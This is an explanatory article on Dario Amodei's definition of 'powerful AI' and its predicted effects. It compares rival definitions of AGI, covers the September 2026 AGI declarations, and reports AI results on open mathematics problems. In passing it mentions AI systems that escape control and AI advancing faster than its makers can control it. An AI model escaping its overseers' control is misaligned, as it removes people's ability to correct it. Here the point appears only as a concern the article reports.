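# Powerful AI: what expert-level capability across many domains means and what it could change

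## The definition of powerful AI and the claim that rests on it

Powerful AI means an AI system that exceeds leading human experts in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of fast copies. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defined the term in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what such a system could do for human welfare. He argued that within five to ten years of powerful AI's arrival, biology and medicine could make as much progress as human scientists alone would make in 50 to 100 years.

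People usually compare change of that size to the industrial revolution, which raised living standards beyond anything in earlier history but took several generations to do it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei also places AI among the rare technologies that remake their surroundings, as the industrial revolution reshaped "every economic and social issue". But he claims that AI would bring this change faster.

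### Models, copies and agents

A modern AI system starts as a neural network, a large web of connected units that each do a simple calculation. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. In training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make later outputs slightly better. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds refine the network, for example by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. The finished set of weights is the trained model. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained models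 that work mainly with text.

Running a model is called inference and is separate from training. Someone supplies an input, and the chips compute an output from weights that no longer change. A single run needs only a small part of the hardware that training took, so a company can load the same weights onto many machines and serve many sessions at once. Each session is a copy, or instance, of the model. Much of Amodei's definition depends on the fact that the chips used for training become free to run copies when training ends.

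An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting without constant instruction, whereas a bare model turns an input into an output and stops. Developers build an agent by surrounding a model with software, called scaffolding, that supplies a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and that returns the result of each action to the model as its next input. Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that no definition is widely accepted and works with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, describes agents more simply as systems that can act, with direct effects on their surroundings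 and on the systems they connect to.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what models and agents can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a benchmark as a "standardised, often quantitative test or metric". A benchmark might contain graduate-level science questions, for example, or real programming faults to repair. Good results in controlled tests often overstate a system's usefulness in real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap, and attributes it partly to tests that cover too few kinds of task and to test questions that leak into the training data. The 2026 report also describes AI ability as jagged, meaning that a system can excel at hard problems and fail at some easy ones. This is a problem for any definition that refers to one overall level of ability, including Amodei's.

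### The six properties

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's LLMs in form, though it might have a different design or combine several models. His definition requires a system to have six properties at once.

Amodei begins with expertise, describing a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch. By intelligence he means a general capacity for solving problems in many domains, and he sets aside the dispute over whether people have one such capacity or several separate ones. Breadth matters as much as level of skill in this definition. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and earned its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, does its one job far better than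 people did, but Amodei still classes it as a narrow tool. If the world had a hundred AlphaFolds and nothing broader, human scientists would still need to choose the questions and work out what to do with the answers.

The system also has every channel that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct an experiment, and give instructions to people or take instructions from them. Without these channels, people would have to act on each answer themselves, which would limit the pace of the work. The definition also sets a stricter requirement, that the system be more skilled than the most capable humans in all of these activities, so a program that proves theorems but struggles with an unfamiliar booking form does not qualify.

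The definition also includes autonomy. Someone can give the system a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it will do it "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when necessary. Without autonomy, human supervision would limit how much work the copies could do. If each copy needed a five-minute human check every hour, one supervisor could keep twelve copies busy, and a million copies would need more than 80,000 supervisors.

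The system has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones. Not requiring a body makes the definition easier to meet, since a system can qualify even if household robots remain poor. Any physical experiment still needs either a machine that accepts commands or a person willing to follow directions. Without either, the system could work only on mathematics, software and text.

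The definition also includes scale, without which powerful AI would amount to one more genius. The resources that trained the model can run millions of instances of it, and each instance takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the number of instances on the size of the computing clusters he expected around 2027. He based the speed on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models run more slowly and better chips run them faster, and he judged that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. He adds that the instances may be limited by how quickly software or the physical world responds.

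Last, the copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned (given extra training) for particular jobs. They could therefore pursue many projects at once, including those that require collaboration, such as designing an aircraft.

Amodei compresses the list into a phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which has been repeated more widely than the list itself. Quartz counted twelve uses of it in his essay of January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he asked readers of that essay to imagine some 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. The image conveys scale better than it conveys how odd the inhabitants would be, since they would all share one set of weights, unlike the citizens of a real country.

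*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) deals with dangers, from systems that escape control to mass unemployment. Amodei repeats the 2024 definition in it word for word. He can use the definition in both essays because it doesn't specify the system's goals or who commands it. It also gives no error rate, so it is unclear whether a system that outdoes Nobel laureates nine times in ten but is confidently wrong the tenth time would count. Nor does it give a price, although a copy that costs more per hour than a human expert would change the world more slowly than a cheap one.

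Amodei prefers "powerful AI" to the widely used term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he finds imprecise and thinks has picked up too much science fiction and hype. AGI usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks. He offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as an alternative to his own term. He worries about tone throughout the essay, because he thinks talk of uploaded minds and space exploration leads people to take the whole subject less seriously. Arena Magazine remarked that others might call the same thing AGI or even superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all fields. Superintelligence is the closer comparison, since a system that only matched ordinary professionals would satisfy some definitions of AGI but fall well short of Amodei's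 definition of powerful AI.

### The compressed century

In the essay, Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon, and asks what happens in the five to ten years after that. His claim is therefore conditional on powerful AI arriving.

His argument is most developed for biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that talent limits the number of these discoveries, because the same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but it took some 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general editing tool. He thinks vastly more talent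 could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. At ten times the pace, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

If the big discoveries account for half of progress and only they speed up tenfold, progress as a whole speeds up about five and a half times (half of ten, plus the unchanged half). To reach ten, the rest of biology has to speed up as well. Amodei addresses this by saying that everything else mostly follows from the big discoveries, and by stressing that powerful AI would do nearly everything biologists do, from designing experiments to directing them. The tenfold figure therefore depends on the whole definition, including the channels and the autonomy, and not only on skill at analysing data.

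Stating the claim in years of human progress lets readers check parts of it against existing trends. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. A hundred years at that pace would cut the death rate by roughly 87 percent, which fits his prediction that most cancer disappears. His stronger hope is for a reduction of 95 percent or more, which would take almost 150 years at the same pace.

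Amodei's confidence drops as he moves away from the laboratory:

- In biology he expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, an end to most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.
- In neuroscience he applies the same tenfold reasoning and expects cures or prevention for most mental illness, along with improvements in everyday mood and focus.
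- On economic development he is hopeful and less sure. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within the period, and he describes growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world as a dream scenario.
- On governance he sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace, and he makes a good outcome depend on democracies gaining and keeping a lead in the technology.
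- On work he expects people to stay economically useful for a while by doing what AI does badly or expensively. In the long run he thinks that this ends and that the economy will need some new arrangement, which he does not claim to know.

Some of the numbers in the development scenario are loose. Amodei says that 20 percent annual growth would lift sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 of output per person to China's current level in five to ten years. At that rate, output per person would be near China's level after ten years, at about $12,400, but only about $5,000 after five.

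He says his list of medical advances is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and concedes that the head of an AI company who praises the benefits of AI can sound like a propagandist. Both admissions are worth keeping in mind, though neither bears on whether the reasoning is sound. He has held to the claim since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, counting from the present instead of from the arrival of powerful AI. In the same essay, he calls on companies to slow down the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up.

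### Instant transformation and almost no effect

Amodei places his view between two positions that he thinks are false. One is that superior intelligence would improve itself and solve every scientific and practical problem within days or even seconds, an event some writers call the Singularity. He answers that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", because hardware takes time to build and living cells take time to grow, whoever is in charge. In a footnote, he considers the objection that AI could overcome such obstacles by building better AI. He thought in 2024 that AI would probably build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would soon limit progress.

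The process Amodei once confined to that footnote has become central to his case. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors, and he gave this as his first reason for slowing down. The two statements can both be true, because the footnote was about the speed of progress outside AI, in places like hospitals and laboratories, while the later warning is about AI advancing faster than its makers' ability to understand and control it.

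The opposite view is that real-world data or the habits of society already set the pace of progress, so intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this view, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very able people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act as well as analyse. This reply is plausible but thin, because a sceptic can grant all of these problems and still expect modest change overall if the problems that matter most to health or income are stuck for other reasons.

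Instead of taking either view, Amodei asks how much faster each field would advance if more intelligence were applied and everything else stayed the same. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence and illustrates it with an air force, which gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes. The answer depends on what else a field needs, such as experiments, data or permission, and he expects that intelligence can be used to get around many of these limits over time. His position falls between the two extremes, but he calls his own predictions radical by most standards.

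### What has to be true

The claim can fail at three separate points, and evidence about one of them settles little about the others.

The claim depends on systems with all six properties existing or being close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". That describes a growing list of fields, but the definition requires most fields at once, along with long autonomous work and a remote worker's full range of skills. A system with uneven abilities could be far above the threshold in mathematics and below it in running a project.

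It also requires the copies' contributions to add up, since one excellent agent is not comparable to a country. Chips and electricity limit how many copies can run and how fast. Copies of a single model may also repeat one another's ideas and mistakes, so the millionth may contribute much less than the first.

The claim also depends on the world responding at the pace claimed. Millions of tireless experts could cooperate well and still spend most of their time waiting for a clinical trial to finish or a power station to open. Whether they would depends partly on science and partly on economies and institutions, and Amodei's essay offers informed guesses about this rather than measurements.

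## Other definitions of the threshold and where they disagree

Alternatives to Amodei's definition of powerful AI set the threshold by what a system can do, by the human work it could take over, or by how much it changes the world. A system can meet one of these definitions and fall far short of another, and much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from people using different definitions.

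### Definitions by ability

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system separately on how well it performs and on how many kinds of task it covers. Their scale for performance has five levels above "no AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
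- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

A system counts as general if it covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so a chess program can be superhuman and still narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI and thought the Competent level came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system that translates Welsh is compared with Welsh translators, most of whom are much better at it than the general public.

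Amodei's threshold is well above Competent and probably above Virtuoso too. The top 1% of a million researchers is 10,000 people, and very few of them will win a Nobel Prize.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of AI at the upper end of the range. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both high speed and many copies. It requires less on quality, since each copy has to outperform the best people, but not necessarily by a wide margin. His case therefore depends heavily on the copies' work adding up, which a single vastly smarter mind would not need.

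*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower threshold and measures it in more detail. It defines AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a single well-educated adult, rather than the pooled skills of all such adults. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. The list has ten domains worth ten points each, and a total score of 100 signifies AGI. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture, with questions such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete.

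They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
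| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their totals are out of date, but the pattern of scores is still instructive. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics for handling school and early university material up to calculus, which is far from research. Both models scored zero for memory storage because they could not keep what they learned from one session to the next. Only a score of 100 counts as AGI. A system with full marks in nine domains and no lasting memory would score 90 and look nearly finished, but it would still lack an ability that every office worker uses daily.

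The framework specifies tasks and lets each assessor choose the questions. This makes it hard for developers to train on the answers, but it also means two assessors could score the same model differently.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is less strict about memory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he treats it as a detail whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad of notes that it rereads later. He cares whether the system learns from its user and adapts, and he says that plain notes have gone "unreasonably far". Hendrycks and colleagues built their tests partly to catch such workarounds, because they want to know whether a system has the underlying ability. An employer would mostly side with Brockman as long as the notes worked, but the stricter test is more useful for predicting where a system will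 fail.

A different complaint is that the word "general" already had a meaning. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In humans, a single underlying factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in test scores. Krakauer ran the same kind of analysis on language models, using four benchmarks as the tests. One factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on, when models specialised in reasoning appeared.

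The later group contains only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Some benchmarks had also become so easy that scores bunched near the top, which by itself weakens correlations. But if the drop is real, a model's average score now predicts any one of its abilities less well than it did at the time of GPT-4.

### Definitions by the work AI could take over

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers who survey experts about the future of AI usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" instead. In their 2012–2013 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues set a higher threshold, reached when "unaided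 machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

A system could fail at nearly half of all work and still meet a definition that says "most", whereas "every" permits no failures. "More cheaply" adds a cost requirement, which Amodei's definition lacks. "Every task" also includes physical tasks, so a system could outperform every living scientist and still not qualify because no robot could install a kitchen.

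Another difficulty with "most economically valuable work" is that the work changes. Most people in 1800 farmed, and machines have long outperformed people at most of what those farmers did, but nobody considers farm machinery AGI. Once machines do a task cheaply, people move to other tasks, and the definition then refers to those. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to the charter's wording, arguing that checking whether a system meets it would require testing against an ever-growing set of tasks. Fixing the list at a particular date would solve much of this, but AI would then be measured against the work of a past economy.

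### Definitions by effect

Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced "transformative AI" in a 2016 essay on the group's views about advanced AI. He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately left open what the AI would be like, so a system lacking many human abilities could still count. He also offered more specific definitions, including AI that can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

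Karnofsky's main definition, of transformative AI, differs from all the others because it describes an outcome, so no test of the system can settle whether it applies. The definition of powerful AI describes an input, which is a certain amount of skill at a certain speed in a certain number of copies. An engineer in 1780 could have measured the power of a steam engine in an afternoon, but could not have used the figure to predict wages in 1880, because those depended on coal, canals, credit, patent law and many later inventions.

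Powerful AI does not imply transformative AI. To infer the second from the first, a person must also assume that more intelligence speeds up the activities that matter most, which is Amodei's marginal return to intelligence, and that people can afford the system and are allowed to use it. If a company built a system with all six of Amodei's properties but used it only for internal research, or if regulators still needed eight years to approve a drug, powerful AI would exist but life outside the company might change slowly.

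AI could also transform the economy without being broadly capable. A collection of narrow tools, each excellent at designing drugs, materials or chips, might do so even if none of them could write a decent letter. Hendrycks and colleagues say their own measure is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". Work-based definitions are more closely tied to economic effects, particularly when they mention cost, but they still concern what machines could do. Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

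Laws and contracts can refer to a system's abilities because anyone with access can test them in the week of its release. Karnofsky's definition describes the outcome most people care about, but it is nearly useless as a trigger for action because historians may need decades to agree that a revolution has happened.

### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Even people who agree to measure ability can reach opposite verdicts, because they add up the results differently. Take an invented system called Osprey, and a scale on which 50 is an ordinary practitioner in a field and 100 is a leading expert:

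| Domain | Osprey's score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 180 |
| Programming | 160 |
| Biology | 120 |
| Medicine | 120 |
| Law | 110 |
| Engineering | 105 |
| Writing | 105 |
| Using unfamiliar software | 60 |
| Running a month-long project | 40 |
| Learning on the job | 10 |

Now take a second invented system, Heron, which scores 95 in every domain. It is slightly worse than the leading expert at everything and has no weak spot. Four reasonable rules split the two systems evenly:

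| Rule | Osprey | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 100 | 101, passes | 95, fails |
| More than half of domains above 100 | 7 of 10, passes | 0 of 10, fails |
| Weakest domain at least 50 | 10, fails | 95, passes |
| Average of at least 90, counting no domain above 100 | 81, fails | 95, passes |

Osprey passes the plain average only because its mathematics score is so high. If that score fell from 180 to 150, its average would drop to 98 and it would fail, although it would still be far better at mathematics than any human and no worse in its weak domains. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by capping each domain at ten points, and the last rule in the table does the same with a cap of 100.

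The right rule depends on what someone wants to use the system for. Osprey is the obvious choice for proving a theorem, where its poor memory for colleagues' names doesn't matter. A project that runs for a month without supervision requires nearly all ten abilities, and a serious weakness in one can make it fail. Heron would be far more useful for that project, even though it isn't the best at any of the ten.

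Amodei's own definition combines the rules. It requires expertise only in "most relevant fields", which Osprey has, but it also requires all six properties together. Osprey runs a month-long project worse than an ordinary manager, so it lacks the autonomy he describes and does not qualify as powerful AI, even if its mathematics improves.

### Whether "human-level" and "general" have a fixed meaning

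The list of domains matters as much as the rule. If an assessor splits "running a month-long project" into planning, delegating and following up, and Osprey scores 40 on each, the list grows to twelve domains and the average falls from 101 to 91, even though the system hasn't changed.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this observation into a general argument. He holds that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone states a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much computing, time and data the system may use. He defines a system's generality as

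$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

Here $A$ is the system, $B$ its budget of resources, $\mu$ the mix of tasks, and $\Pi$ the score on a task $\tau$ drawn from that mix. Generality is the average score over a stated mix of tasks. He also gives a stricter version, the score that a system reaches on all but a small fraction $\delta$ of tasks. If Osprey's ten domains come up equally often, its score by this measure is 40 when $\delta$ is 10 percent and 105 when $\delta$ is 30 percent.

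On this view, "human-level" fails as a definition because people differ widely in talent, schooling, culture and access to tools, so there is no single human level to compare with. People are also good only at the mix of tasks their surroundings have trained them for. They are very bad at large-scale arithmetic, for example, which any calculator does easily.

A definition can answer Majumdar's argument by fixing its reference point, as the better ones do. Morris and colleagues use percentiles of skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult and a list of tests. These choices are partly arbitrary, like the choice of a pass mark, but they make a claim checkable. Majumdar's argument is strongest against statements that leave everything unspecified, which he calls undefined rather than false.

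Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general, because they can move it onto tasks where its performance collapses. How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an assessor swaps one task in a hundred for a much harder one, the average can fall by at most 0.01, which changes the verdict only if the system was barely above the threshold. Buyers should worry more about a system that fails when every task is slightly reworded, because then its average can collapse.

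His last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, and that a system therefore cannot certify itself. This limits what can be proved, but testers can still judge a system on a sample of its performance, as a driving examiner does without proving that a candidate will cope with every road.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, object to using human ability as the model of generality. They argue that human intelligence is specialised for survival in the physical world and only seems general to us because we cannot see our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, who plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. Bats can also find their way by echo, which most people cannot do. They therefore consider a definition based on human ability inconsistent,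 and also too narrow because it leaves out useful things that no human can do.

They also argue from limited resources. The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning states that no single method works best on every possible problem, and a system that spreads finite energy over endless tasks can give almost none to each. They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns a new task.

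Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general in that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

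People cannot learn everything, but almost everyone who uses the term AGI wants a machine that can do a chemist's job and then a lawyer's, not one that solves every conceivable problem. The "no free lunch" theorem is also weaker support than it seems, because it averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about share a lot of structure, such as language, logic and cause and effect, so a single model can be good at many of them.

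The proposed replacement still requires someone to decide which tasks are "important", much as the old definition required someone to decide which work is "economically valuable". Its emphasis on learning is an improvement, though, because testing a list of skills today reveals little about how a system would handle a job that changes next month. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Amodei's definition, which names fields, requires results and allows for specialised copies, so a datacenter full of specialists could meet it.

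### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was vaguer in the Stratechery interview, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

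Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said without hedging that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) covered his declaration on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang's post on X also mentioned the Nvidia hardware behind Astra, according to Kanchwala in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. It was his second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models, and OpenAI had used more than 100,000 of them on Astra. Both men profit when people believe that AGI is here, which is a reason to ask for their evidence but doesn't prove them wrong.

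The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, looked for that evidence a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether a machine can do the jobs that people get paid for. More recently, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, with success on eight counting as strong evidence of generality.

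The society found evidence that Astra has several of the abilities these tests target, but nobody had tested it directly on others, and the society concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Results can also depend heavily on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 measures how a system works out the goal in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, which is close to the adaptability that Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that connects models to the test. The same model scored 99.9 percent with software that gave it a form of memory by preserving its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisation behind the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

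The AGI Society also distinguishes a model's capabilities from its maker's. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The work is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's systems as a group than about Astra alone.

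Whether Brockman was right depends on which definition he had in mind. If he meant DeepMind's Competent level, which requires performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, his statement is defensible. On the survey definition, which covers every task, including physical ones, it is wrong because Astra cannot repair a boiler. Whatever the model's abilities, a press briefing on release day could not have shown that it was transformative.

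A few years earlier, the same words from an OpenAI executive could have had large financial consequences. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and some of its rights were due to end once OpenAI reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could originally decide when that had happened, and that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration.

In October 2025, the companies changed this by agreeing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement named no test for the panel to apply, so the experts might have had to settle a question on which their field had never agreed,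 with billions of dollars at stake.

Six months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments run through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes these remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, calls AGI a marketing term.

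## Tests and solved problems: how current systems compare with leading experts

Tests can measure three of the six properties in Amodei's definition of powerful AI: expertise, the skills of a remote worker, and autonomy. As of late 2026, the results are most impressive for expertise, especially in mathematics, where AI systems have settled questions that leading experts had failed to answer for decades.

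### Open problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that he built it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, over about 41 days. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, so the theorem can count as proved without anyone reading them all. Lean's maintainers certified the proof the next day.

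Alpöge did part of the thinking. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A strong mathematician and an AI together proved a hypothesis that had been open for more than 160 years, but it is unclear how far a weaker user would have got with the same model. Hutchison reports that OpenAI's agents had needed about 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

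*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) offers broader evidence than one or two famous theorems, which could be lucky choices of target. It ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them and checks what happened to the top 100. Thirty-two of them were resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of results from AI systems and from people working with heavy AI help. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

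Any count of solved problems depends on the list. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, described solved problems from existing lists as a crude measure of progress. Ranking problems by mentions in papers favors famous ones, which AI companies have good reason to aim at, so the rate for thousands of obscure problems may be quite different. A problem listed as "open" may also have been solved already. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those had been solved years earlier without anyone noticing. This is less of a concern for the top 100, because mathematicians would have noticed a solution to a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

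djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support some people's suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for by brute force. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in two of OpenAI's solutions. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and thought the two problems could hardly be further apart.

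Around the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at a computing cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that at most 1 to 5 percent of the attempts had worked. If so, each solution cost between $40,000 and $200,000 once failed attempts are included, which is still cheap for such problems. The commenter also noted that AI systems had by then solved 3 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a list that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains.

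First Proof avoids the difficulty by setting the problems in advance. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Johnson reported for the Washington Post that thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten problems, and that seven of the ten received a passing answer from at least one system. That count combines the four systems' results, so it's possible that no single system solved all seven.

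Errors are a problem mainly in proofs that no computer has checked. According to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October, then withdrew three and revised 14 within a day. A wrong sign had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The withdrawn or revised manuscripts were about 2 percent of the total, but that counts only the errors readers found in the first day.

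AI now passes Amodei's test for mathematics, which is to prove unsolved theorems. Only three years ago, leading models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

### Diagnosis and research judgement

Few fields outside mathematics have such clear-cut problems, so researchers in other fields usually compare AI directly with people. The result depends heavily on which people they choose.

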